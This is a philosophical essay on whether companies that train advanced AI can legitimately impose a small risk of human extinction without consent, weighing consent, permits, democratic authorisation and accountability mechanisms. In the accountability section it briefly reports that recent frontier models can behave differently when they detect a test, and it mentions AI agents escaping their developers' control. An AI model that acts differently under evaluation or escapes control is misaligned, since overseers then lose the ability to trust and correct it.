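# Legitimacy Without Consent for Developers of Advanced AI

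## What does legitimacy mean, and why look beyond consent?

In political philosophy, legitimacy is an actor's moral standing to exercise power or make decisions over other people. Philosophers have mostly asked about the legitimacy of states, which tax, command and punish people who never chose to live under them. A similar question now arises about frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) and the governments that permit their work. Some researchers believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. If they are right, a company that builds it puts all of humanity at risk and has no way to get everyone's permission.

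In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger riding in the back of a taxi with two close relatives. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger says no. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to release the model GPT-5. Nobody has reliable odds for the AI case, and both the possible good and the number of lives at stake are vastly larger. The driver also asked first, while Altman "has asked very few or perhaps none" of the other eight billion people. Häggström thinks all of these differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver.

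That seems to pass over the stakes too quickly. Much of the recklessness of the taxi driver's jump comes from taking the risk to save only five minutes. If one of the three passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital lay across the canal, the jump might be a sensible gamble. But a driver who jumped without asking the other two, both alert adults, would still be making a decision that was partly theirs, even if the car landed safely.

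Now suppose a company plans a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. Its staff judge that the run has a 1% chance of killing everyone on Earth and that, if all goes well, it will bring large benefits, such as new medicines. The 1% figure is illustrative, taken from the taxi driver example, and does not estimate the danger of any real system. (Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages, and grants that others can contest this.) Whether the company may impose the risk is a separate question from how large the risk really is, so we can ask it using the company's own estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

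### Legitimacy and its neighbours

Legitimacy is distinct from justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the philosopher John Rawls thought that both draw on the same political values but that legitimacy demands less, so every just institution is legitimate, but an unjust one can be too. Others, including Philip Pettit, separate the two more sharply. Pettit holds that even a state that imposes a just order is illegitimate if it does so in the wrong way. If they are right, a company could plan to share the benefits of its training run with perfect fairness and still lack the standing to take risks to obtain them.

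Safety is also different from legitimacy, and Häggström gives a good example. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first detonation of a nuclear bomb, there was some uncertainty about whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the question, found ignition very unlikely, and ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so the test was safe in that respect, but the people in charge did not know this at the time. The test's safety does not show that a few officials and scientists had the standing to take what they believed was a small risk with everyone's life.

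Lawfulness is not enough to establish legitimacy either. People call a government legitimate when it came to power and rules by the accepted laws of its state. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) argues that lawfulness shows that a state is good in one way, but not that it has the special relationship with any particular person that would give it a right to rule that person. A training run may likewise be legal in the country where the computers are, but most of the people it puts at risk live elsewhere.

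Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that someone holds power rightfully. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in roughly this sense, and most social scientists have followed him because such beliefs help to explain why people obey. But perceived legitimacy is a poor account of moral standing. Simmons objects that it turns a judgment about the state into a judgment about its subjects, and that a government could then make itself legitimate by indoctrination. He adds that a state could have every right to rule and still lack the support of deceived or frightened subjects. The political theorist David Beetham, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes a middle position that power is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they believe it legitimate. For AI developers, a favourable opinion poll is therefore evidence about trust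 and may bear on legitimacy, but a company could also get a favourable poll through good advertising.

### A right to command and a reason to act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* orders the senses of "legitimate" from weak to strong. In the weakest sense, an authority is only justified in coercing people. An army that occupies a territory after a just war may be right to coerce the inhabitants, but they owe it no obedience and may be equally right to try to escape. In the strongest sense, an authority has a right to rule, and its subjects have a duty to obey its commands because it issued them, whatever their content.

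Simmons uses "legitimacy" in a strong sense. A legitimate state has an exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them comply, and to force them if they do not. Justifying a state, by contrast, means showing that a state of that kind is morally acceptable and better to have than not. He compares the state to an insurance company, which may be efficient, charitable and good for its willing clients but still has no right to enrol an unwilling person and send a bill. An institution's claims over a particular person have to come from its dealings with that person, not from its general virtues.

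A company doing a training run does not command anyone, so the strong notion of legitimacy does not fit it well. The company needs something closer to permission to impose a risk. But the gap that Simmons describes still exists, and may be wider. He takes his argument from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who allowed any number of willing people to form a political society because "it injures not the freedom of the rest", who stay as they were. Staff, investors and customers who want the training run cannot claim the same about everyone else. An insurance company leaves alone the people who decline its policies, but a training run with a 1% chance of killing everyone also endangers the people who object to it.

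The closest parallel in the literature is geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate to counter global warming. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong separates the legitimacy of a decision to deploy it from the moral justification owed to each person at risk. Wong notes that a broader use of "legitimacy" would cover both. The broader use suits AI better because the power in dispute is the power to impose the risk.

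Simmons also allows that some acts need no special standing. Anyone may restrain a rapist, and even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rape. Anyone may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp an overloaded lifeboat. A developer could try to describe its training run as an act of this kind, but it would have to show that there is an emergency and that the run is a way out of it.

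### Why consent appeals

For centuries Christian Europe held, with St Paul, that rulers get their authority from God and that subjects have no say in it. Simmons (1979) recounts in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* how consent theory developed in opposition to this doctrine during the rebellions of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Its premise is that people are naturally free. They have duties to one another, but nobody has to obey anyone else by nature, and so, in Locke's words, no one can be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent".

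Simmons thinks consent matters because it protects people's freedom to choose, which can conflict with their interests. Someone born into a perfect state, devoted to the good of its members, would still be free to decline membership. Consent is also clear in the way a promise is, and promises are about as uncontroversial a source of obligation as morality offers. People who freely agree to something also usually have no grounds to complain that it wronged them.

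Consent is also central to medical and research ethics. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, made the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Patients may refuse treatment even when refusal harms their health. Someone who applies this idea to AI companies will naturally say that nobody may run a lethal experiment on people who have not agreed to take part.

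However, agreement binds only under certain conditions. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons lists five: the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent, act voluntarily, and agree to something that agreement can authorise. Most of these are hard to meet for the training run. The company can only guess at the odds, so it cannot tell anyone the true ones. Many of the people at risk are small children. An adult who signs also gives away other people's safety, because an accident that killed the signatory would also kill a neighbour who refused.

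### One refusal is enough

Suppose the company tried to get everyone's consent anyway. Häggström explains the difficulty by drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who has written about informed consent outside medicine. Informed consent includes the option to refuse, so a patient who says no does not have the operation. If a project affects everyone, the same rule gives every person a veto. Even if only one person in a billion refused, about eight people would refuse, and one refusal is enough to stop the project. The requirement would in effect ban the project, along with any other that affects a great many people. The company might instead seek the agreement of a large majority. But the people who said no would still bear the risk, and Hansson does not call this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

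A critic of AI development may be happy to accept the ban. Häggström worries that giving everyone a veto would halt technological progress, but the critic could reply that vetoes should apply only to projects that might kill everybody, which would exempt railways and vaccines. I think this reply is better than it first looks.

 

Requiring everyone's consent is a problem, though, when a project carries a small risk of catastrophe but would reduce a larger one. If a scheme to cool the planet has a slight chance of ending in disaster, and doing nothing has a greater chance, one person's refusal could leave everyone else facing the greater danger, to which nobody consented either. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue along similar lines that consent to solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, is not absolute and that overriding it is sometimes permissible.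 David Estlund proposes more generally that a refusal may lack force when refusing is plainly wrong. Neither argument shows that the training run is such a case, but both show that giving everyone a veto is a doubtful ideal as well as an impractical one.

Obtaining consent to geoengineering faces serious practical obstacles. Wong observes that people who do not yet exist cannot consent, that deep scientific uncertainty makes it hard to inform those who do, and that agreement is hardly voluntary when nobody can opt out. Drafters of rules for geoengineering have softened their wording accordingly. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of such rules, researchers should notify and consult the people affected "wherever possible", and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer say researchers should secure the consent of the global public "in some appropriate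 form", which leaves largely open what would count as consent. According to Wong, the three argued for informed consent in 2009 but by 2013 had given up the medical version of it in favour of political legitimacy.

Häggström makes a similar move, conceding that the medical notion does not suit engineering on the scale of a society and asking instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", meaning elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met. This is a serious demand, but it relies on consent less than the wording suggests. People who were outvoted have not consented, and neither have foreigners, who had no vote. If an election can give a company standing over these people, it must be because the vote was fair or because of something else about it, and that claim needs its own argument.

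Consent is also limited because people, however many are asked, can only say yes or no to a finished plan. Someone else has already drawn it up and rejected the alternatives, such as a slower programme or a narrower system.

### Silence and imagined agreement

Consent theorists have long tried to base legitimacy on less than explicit consent. Simmons agrees that silence can be real consent. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. When nobody speaks, the members have tacitly consented, and their consent is as real and binding as a show of hands.

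Silence counts as consent only if people know that their consent is called for and have a definite period in which to object. Objecting must also be reasonably easy and must not have severe consequences for them. If a chairman asked objectors to signal by cutting off an arm, their silence would not be consent. By this standard, the world's silence about a training run is not consent either, unless the company has announced the run, explained the danger, and given people everywhere an easy way to object by a known date. Using a chatbot is not consent to the run, because a customer who accepts a product's terms has not been asked about a risk to the survival of the species.

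Even a proper announcement might fall short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relates a variation by the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer in which a window washer swings into the boardroom, proposes the new date and asks for objections. Silence now settles nothing, because the window washer had no business proposing it. An AI company that invited the world to object might be in the chairman's position or in the window washer's, and the invitation cannot itself decide which. (Where no authority exists yet, the entry adds, perhaps anyone may make the proposal.)

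David Hume rejected the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared it to saying that a man who was carried onto a ship accepts the captain's authority by not leaping into the sea. The encyclopedia replies that harsh alternatives do not always void an agreement, since soldiers who surrender to save their lives are still bound by their word. But this reply assumes that the person has some alternative. Hume's passenger could leap into the sea, terrible as that is, while a person who wants to escape the risk of the training run has no alternative.

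Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under some imagined condition. Immanuel Kant used it to test laws, holding that a law is rightful only if everyone could have consented to it. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Simmons accepts one variety as genuine, the consent that a real person would have given if able, which is how doctors justify treating an unconscious casualty. He regards claims about what fully rational people would accept, or what people would have said if pressed, as arguments that the arrangement is good, and thinks the talk of consent adds nothing to them. The same applies if a company defends the training run by saying that any sensible person would take a 1% risk for such benefits. The company may be right, but it has only given its assessment of the bargain, and the living adults on whom it proposes to impose that bargain, unlike the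 unconscious casualty, could be asked.

Many philosophers think Simmons asks too much. Rawls and others hold that legitimacy depends on what reasonable people could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a different objection, that strict consent theory lets people withhold agreement from a perfectly just state out of spite, or to enjoy its benefits without sharing the burdens. Simmons can answer that such people still have ordinary moral duties, which the state did not create. That seems right, but it is less reassuring where everyone's safety depends on everyone following the same rules.

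### States have not asked either

Simmons concludes that "no existing states are legitimate" because, he thinks, none has the consent of even a majority of its subjects. He still holds that some illegitimate states are decent and do a great deal of good, which gives people moral reasons to support them. He also denies that people may ignore the law, since much of what it forbids is wrong anyway.

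Lack of consent, then, is not a problem unique to AI developers. If it makes a company training advanced AI illegitimate, it also makes the parliament that might regulate that company illegitimate, and it is little help in deciding which of them should have final authority. Anyone who finds it absurd to call states illegitimate on these grounds has a reason to doubt that legitimacy requires consent.

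Even so, a state may be able to earn legitimacy in ways that a company imposing a risk on everyone cannot. For Simmons, legitimacy holds person by person, so a state can be legitimate towards those who agreed and illegitimate towards the rest. It also comes in degrees, and he suggests that a state might earn more of it by, for example, offering different classes of citizenship or helping people who want to emigrate. The company cannot limit the risk to its willing customers, and there is no country where the others could move to escape it.

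Those who doubt that consent is necessary, or have lost hope of getting it, have proposed other tests of legitimate power. One is accountability, which requires an actor to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Another is contestability, which means that people subject to a decision can always challenge it before a body that can change or stop it. Public justification requires the actor to defend its decision with reasons that reasonable people of differing outlooks could accept. A fair procedure treats those affected as equals and can justify the outcome even to those who lose. The last test is good results, which Hume chose when he rejected consent and based the authority of governments on the benefits they bring.

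## Do private companies need legitimacy, or only to obey the law?

A frontier developer can object that philosophers devised all of these tests mainly for rulers, and a company rules nobody. On this view, the company only has to obey the law, like any other business, and questions of legitimacy are for the governments that write the law.

### The case for obeying the law and no more

In *A Friedman doctrine*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argues that executives work for a company's owners and should usually make them as much money as possible within the rules of society. His argument is partly political. An executive who spends company money on a social goal, such as cutting pollution further than the law requires, in effect taxes the shareholders, customers or workers and decides how to spend the proceeds. Taxing and spending are the work of governments, and nobody elected the executive.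 By this reasoning, a developer that tried to weigh the interests of humanity would be taking on a job it has no right to do. It would respect democracy more by following the rules and leaving that job to legislators.

People also impose risks on one another all the time without any claim to legitimacy. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of driving, which exposes others to a risk of injury that most people find reasonable. A chemical plant endangers the town around it. Even ordinary acts can carry a risk to the whole world. Häggström points out that crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. If every global risk needed public authorisation, crossing the street would need it too.

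The principle of liberty also supports asking companies only to obey the law. In a free society, people may do what the law does not forbid without first having to justify it. If a legitimate legislature knows about advanced AI and declines to ban it, critics who wanted a ban have little basis for insisting that companies act as if one had passed.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need official approval to try something new. In *Permissionless Innovation* he argues that requiring approval leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. His main example is nuclear power, which he thinks precautionary regulation has nearly eliminated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that the urge to legislate is usually stronger than the case for doing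 so. Many industries already work on Thierer's principle. *Between Permission and Protection* (Larouche and Yu, 2025) contrasts the law on medicines, which requires evidence of benefit before release, with a permissive approach that allows products to be released without prior examination.

However, Thierer allows an exception in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, where he accepts stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". An accident in the 1% training run would be irreversible and catastrophic but not highly probable, so the exception does not cover the run if a harm must have all five features. It might not cover a 20% chance of extinction either, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. A more sensible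 rule would require a lower probability for worse harms. Permissive policy also relies on courts and regulators to remedy harm afterwards, which they can do for a faulty scooter but not for human extinction.

Friedman's argument has a similar limit. He defends markets because cooperation in them is voluntary, so everyone involved either benefits or can stay out. He grants that this is not always feasible and that some matters need politics. A risk to people who have bought nothing and cannot stay out looks like one of them. His rules of society also include ethical custom, which is unlikely to let a business risk its neighbours' lives. If the law has not dealt with the risk, an executive who goes ahead is deciding a public question without having been chosen to do so, which is what Friedman objected to. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, seems to see the difficulty.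 He answered "No one. Honestly, no one" when an interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman (Fortune, 2025).

### Power without commands

The claim that companies issue no commands matters only if power consists of commanding. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) understands power more broadly, as one agent's ability to significantly affect another's interests, options, beliefs or desires when the other cannot do the same in return. If Alice breaks Bob's arm, she exercises power over him without ordering him to do anything.

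Lazar measures power by how much it can do to a person, how much of that person's life it reaches, and how many people it covers. He counts exposure to risk as well as harm. Most of his examples are systems already in use, such as search engines and the software that ranks social media posts. But the training run scores near the top on all three measures, because a few managers would be putting everything in everyone's life at risk.

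Power of this kind is open to objection even when its holders mean well. It can limit people's freedom, it makes them unequal to whoever holds it, and it takes decisions about their shared life out of their hands. Lazar thinks enough good might outweigh these objections, but that to answer them fully, the holder must use power for the right ends (the "what" standard), in the right way ("how"), and with the authority to use it ("who"). A company that cured cancer through a careful process would meet the first two standards but could still lack the authority to use its power.

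He illustrates the third with contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Smartphone apps could help find people whom a patient had met before showing symptoms. They would probably have done this best if health workers could combine the phone data with their own interviews, but that might have created a central database of people's contacts and weakened their privacy. On most phones, the apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into the health workers' tracing. Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but he objects that the public health authorities of democratic countries should have made the choice.

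A defender of the companies could say that they only decided what their own products would do, and that any parliament could have passed a law requiring something else. This is a fair defense of their decisions on contact tracing, where they withheld help that they arguably did not owe. It is a much weaker defense of the training run, which would endanger people whether or not they used the company's products.

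The more serious worry about Lazar's account is that it covers too much. In his sense, a large employer has power over its staff and a popular newspaper has power over its readers. He accepts that not every use of power has to meet the strictest procedural standards, which he reserves mainly for governing, meaning setting and enforcing rules. A training run enforces no rules. But under his test of authority, the more important and pervasive an institution is in people's lives, the more its authority should come from them. That test seems to apply strongly to a project that might kill everyone, since it is hard to think of one that matters more to people.

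### Is it political power?

Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, offers a narrower account that seems to help the company. He holds that an actor is politically legitimate if and only if it is morally justified in wielding political power, which means attempting a monopoly, within some jurisdiction, on making, applying and enforcing laws. A state differs from someone who merely coerces people because it attempts this monopoly, and so also tries to suppress anyone who would enforce rival rules.

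The training run does not fit this definition. The company claims no jurisdiction and makes no laws, and it would be legally bound to stop if a legislature banned the run. Accepting a 1% risk does not make the company a lawmaker, even though it fixes the level of danger for everyone, much as a safety law would. A factory that poisons a river also decides how clean the water will be for everyone downstream, and it is not a lawmaker. Companies have sometimes held political power in the full sense. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) compares today's technology giants with the East India Company, which had its own army in the early nineteenth century, but AI developers, though they influence governments, have no armies.

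So the company is right that it does not need the kind of legitimacy a state needs, but that doesn't mean it needs none. The factory still has to justify poisoning the river, even though it governs nobody.

### Drivers, chemical plants and the training run

Comparing an AI company to a driver or a chemical plant helps the company less than it seems to. If any imposition of risk can need justifying, the company's defender can reply that drivers and chemical plants also impose risks and seem to need no special authority to do so.

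| | Driver | Chemical plant | 1% training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Usually a few people | A town or region | Everyone |
| Avoidability | Partial; most people also use roads | Neighbours can move, at a cost | None |
| Insurance | Can pay victims or their families | Can pay for many accidents, up to a limit | Nobody left to pay or to receive payment |
| Existing law | Licences, speed limits, vehicle inspections | Safety rules and strict liability | Some transparency and audit rules |

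A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Häggström is wary of this kind of multiplication when the probability is tiny. He also would not object to a manoeuvre in traffic, or to an AI model, with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of disaster. This answers the example of crossing the street, because it accepts that some risks to everyone are too small to need anybody's permission. The argument is over the threshold. Häggström does not give an exact one, but he puts the burden on developers to show before release that the risk is small.

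Risks also add up across models. Häggström warns that a company that accepts a 2% risk of extinction for one model would presumably accept it for the next, as would its rivals, and that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risk were 1% each time and independent, extinction would become more likely than not after 69 runs. Road deaths add up too, but the survivors can change the rules after each crash.

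Drivers endanger one another. Someone who dislikes the risk can avoid busy roads to some extent, and most people benefit from the same freedom to travel that puts them at risk. The risk from the training run is one-sided, because nobody outside the company exposes its managers to a comparable danger. Some of the people at risk would share in the benefits, but none of them could avoid the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found a similar split for AI risks in general. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for addressing these risks to developers and governments, but judged that the most vulnerable people were largely outside those groups.

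Insurance makes some risks easier to defend because it pays the victims and its price encourages the person taking the risk to be careful. Strict liability, which makes a business answer for harm even if it was not careless, has a similar effect. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that the law applies strict liability to chemicals that escape into air or water, and suggests extending it to AI agents that escape their developers' control. This could work for an accident that courts and companies survived. It could not compensate anyone for human extinction, and the threat of bankruptcy would deter a company only if it feared bankruptcy more than the deaths of its own staff.

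The last row of the table weakens the company's case most. Drivers act with public authorisation, since they hold licences and legislatures have debated how fast they may go. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that car companies cannot refuse inspection of their vehicles by state-approved mechanics, whereas neither the law nor the market is strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. The rules for AI are changing, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an American draft bill that would require frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors. But the example of the driver was supposed to show that people may impose risks on others without asking the public. Because the public has already been asked, the example supports a system of permits instead.

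### Agents of democracy

A company might try to supply the missing authority itself by publishing its plans, consulting the public and submitting to outside criticism. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political scientists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal distinguish "agents of democracy", which strengthen democratic values such as transparency, accountability and inclusion, from "democratic agents", which make laws or policies on behalf of other people. Such measures could make technology companies agents of democracy, provided they are more than a way of winning customers' trust, but would not make them democratic agents, because nobody has authorised them to decide for others.

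Authorisation can be direct, as when citizens of the European Union elect its parliament, or indirect, as when an authorised body delegates a task. Erman and Furendal give the example of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how states apply the laws of war. States have usually delegated such work to organisations with moral authority, which comes from pursuing aims that most people find good. AI companies have other kinds of authority, based on their knowledge of the technology and the influence that their money and market position give them. Neither makes them representatives of the public. Even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' worries to an international body would be speaking for people who had not chosen it.

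Governments of almost every kind already regulate lethal risks, so the objection that public control asks for too much democracy has little force when applied to the lethal risks of AI. The objection has some force against public control of everything an AI company does. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) suggest that AI should arguably be under democratic control because it affects everyone, but fashions, prices and new religions also affect a great many people. Friedman feared a doctrine that would extend politics to every human activity.

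Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar conclusion about companies that imitate public institutions. Meta set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts and publishes reasoned opinions, much as a court does. Abiri thinks such bodies can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company's power to make them. He is writing about perceived legitimacy, but the point also applies to moral standing, since a fair hearing does not show that the judge had jurisdiction.

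### A company's own standing, or a permit

One way a company could claim legitimacy is to meet the standards itself, from accountability to fair procedure. It would then have standing of its own, much as a well-run charity may earn a say in a town's affairs. Erman and Furendal give reasons to doubt that a company could become fully legitimate this way. It could do much to improve how it uses its power, but the question of who authorised it would remain unless it answered to a forum that had real authority over it and a mandate from the people at risk.

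The other way is to act under permission from a public body that meets the standards. Buchanan similarly says that prison administrators exercise power delegated by the state, or at least with the state's permission. They need no mandate of their own. A developer with a permit could likewise say that a legitimate authority had considered the risk and allowed it.

This route also has conditions. A legislature that has never considered the training run has not permitted it, just as board members have not consented to a change nobody told them about. The body that gives permission must also have the standing it passes on to the developer. Buchanan holds that where democratic authorisation is possible, only a democratic government can be legitimate, so on his view a dictatorship's permit might give a developer little legitimacy. Even a democratic country's permit would cover foreigners only if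 there were some further reason why that country could decide for them.

It is less clear how much legitimacy a permit gives a company that helped write the law. Erman and Furendal accept that lawmakers may need advice from technical experts, but they warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. They mention that OpenAI lobbied lawmakers during the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Thierer, who wants far less regulation than they do, shares the worry and cites complaints that AI companies are trying to use the law to keep out competitors.

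A company's help does not always invalidate the permission, though. Drug makers run many of the trials that regulators rely on, but a regulator's approval is still meaningful because its own scientists can check the data, demand more and reject the drug. Similarly, an AI company's permit should count if legislators had independent advice, heard from the company's critics and could have refused, even if company lawyers suggested some of the wording. But if only people who worked for the company could tell legislators whether the risk was 1% or 20%, the company in effect granted itself the permit.

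## Can anyone be held to account for a catastrophe?

A legislature that has to take a company's word for the risk will also have trouble holding that company to account. The difficulty is much older than AI. In 1215 Magna Carta made clear that the king of England had to answer to his barons for his conduct, and what could happen if his answer was unsatisfactory. As Kun recounts, the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number to watch over the peace. Four of the twenty-five could take a complaint to the king and claim redress. If he gave none, the whole group could enforce the charter "with all their might", which meant war.

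### Information, debate and judgment

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reduces accountability to information, debate and judgment (with consequences), and uses these three conditions to rate the ways public bodies and companies now oversee AI.

Sometimes the forum lacks information because the actor keeps secrets. Some American courts use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend, and its developer protects the method as a trade secret. Rost thinks disclosure would largely solve this, since anyone with statistical training could check such a simple program. Frontier models are harder to check because recent ones can behave differently when they detect a test. Even if a company opened all its records to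 a regulator, both might still be wrong about the danger.

Debate is missing when a company publishes a safety report but nobody can make the company answer questions about it. Bovens therefore considers transparency useful for accountability but not sufficient. He takes a similar view of consultation. Commenters may improve a plan, but the planners do not have to justify themselves to anyone.

Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens agrees that a sanction must be possible, but he thinks it can be informal and can come from someone other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often cannot punish an agency, but parliament can read the ombudsman's report and put pressure on the minister. If nobody could act on a company's bad answers, the company would be attending its hearing only as a courtesy.

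Some ways of restraining the powerful are not forms of accountability. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) retells the plot of Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas tries to cool the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. Some countries stand to lose from the new climate and have no lawful say in it, so they send spies, and one of them sends soldiers. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, would say that the soldiers restrain the billionaire without holding him to account, because accountability requires some general recognition of the standards that apply and of the authority of those who apply them.

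### Seven mechanisms

The political scientists Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms in world politics. Their examples are mostly governments and international organisations. The table applies each mechanism to an imaginary AI company.

| Mechanism | Who imposes the cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors within an organisation | The chief executive dismisses a manager who hid a test result |
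| Supervisory | A body that oversees another | A regulator restricts what the company may train |
| Fiscal | Funders | A ministry withholds the rest of a research grant |
| Legal | Courts | A judge orders the company to pay damages |
| Market | Investors and customers | Business customers move to a rival |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Other developers stop sharing safety research |
| Reputational | The wider public | Graduates no longer want to work there |

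The first four depend mainly on delegation, because someone has given the actor a job, power or money and can take it back. The other three depend on participation by people who never appointed the actor but can withhold their business, help or good opinion.

Companies answer to the states that charter them and to those states' courts. Outside those states, Grant and Keohane think, companies answer mainly to markets and public opinion, which most affect companies with a brand to protect. In the late 1990s, activists could hurt Nike over conditions in its contractors' factories, even though it had not necessarily broken any law. Boycotts would put less pressure on an AI company that kept its strongest model for its own use, because it would be selling less to the public.

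The public can also punish the wrong party. In 1995 Greenpeace said that an oil rig Shell planned to sink in the North Sea contained 5,000 tons of oil. The campaign badly harmed Shell before Greenpeace admitted it had greatly overestimated the amount.

Investors are better informed than the public, but they are poorly placed to hold a developer to account for the 1% training run. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object when a company gains at the expense of outsiders.

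### Whom must a developer answer to?

Under what Grant and Keohane call the delegation model, the powerful answer to those who gave them power, whereas under the participation model they answer to those whom their actions affect. The choice between these models explains a long quarrel over the World Bank. Its officials consider it accountable because they answer to the governments that set it up, while its critics call it unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people whose lives its loans change. In a national democracy, the powerful usually answer to the same people under both models, since the voters both grant the power and live with the results.

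An AI company is in a worse position than the World Bank, because its power comes from shareholders and no body representing the world's population authorised it. If it answers only to those who delegated its power, it answers to the people with the most money to gain. A government permit would also make it answer to a state, but not to the people at risk in other countries.

The participation model needs a rule for deciding who gets a say. The all-affected principle gives one to everyone a decision affects. Its main rival, the all-subjected principle, gives one only to people the decision binds, as a country's laws bind its residents. The all-subjected principle is very convenient for a developer, because a training run binds nobody and the company would therefore owe nobody a say in it.

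Critics of the all-affected principle object that it includes far too many people. Grant and Keohane observe that it would entitle everyone who buys petrol to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, recalls Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may care deeply about whom a person marries but have no right to vote on it. However, the suitors had no right to the marriage and the motorists had no right to cheap petrol, whereas the people whom a training run might kill have a right to their lives. A narrower principle that counted only people whose lives or other basic interests were at stake would exclude the suitors and most motorists but include everyone whom the run endangers.

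It also has to cover people who may turn out to be unharmed. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle applies to those whom a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. If only actual harm counts, the company cannot know whom it must answer to until the run is over. If only probable harm counts, a 1% risk gives nobody a claim. That leaves possible harm, which the political theorist Robert Goodin prefers. According to Fung and Gray, he would let everyone in the world vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. This seems excessive for most decisions, but for the training run it identifies the right people, even if such a vote would be impossible to hold.

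Foreigners are on that list on the same terms as citizens. The all-subjected principle seems to give them no claim, though Valentini shows that it doesn't clearly exclude them. American law forbids everyone on Earth to steal on American territory, so in a sense everyone is subject to it. By the same reasoning, everyone is subject to a law that permits the training run and forbids outsiders to break in and stop it. But this is a roundabout way of including foreigners, whose complaint is that the run might kill them, not that American trespass law binds them.

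Both principles include children, who have to obey the law and would die in the same accident as everyone else. Few people would conclude that five-year-olds should vote. Valentini separates the question of who should decide from that of whose interests the deciders should consider, and thinks being affected matters more to the second. Adults can decide for a child, provided they have to consider the child's interests as well as their own.

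Future people are the hardest case. *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?* (Gosseries, 2021) argues that no generation can rule another it will never meet, because ruling includes enforcement, the dead cannot enforce anything, and later people can repeal the laws they inherit. The all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who are ruled, so distant generations have no claim under it to a say in present decisions. Gosseries counts this against the principle, because it would be odd to need democratic legitimacy to regulate the colour of future ice cream but not to decide whether humanity survives.

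In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that the living can affect people several generations ahead. This is somewhat plausible in the case of extinction, since people who never exist cannot suffer a loss. The dispute matters less for the training run than it might elsewhere, because eight billion living people are already at risk. Gosseries also concedes that nobody can bring future people into a present decision, so even a sound requirement to include them would go unmet. The living can still decide legitimately among themselves and accept duties of justice that future people cannot enforce.

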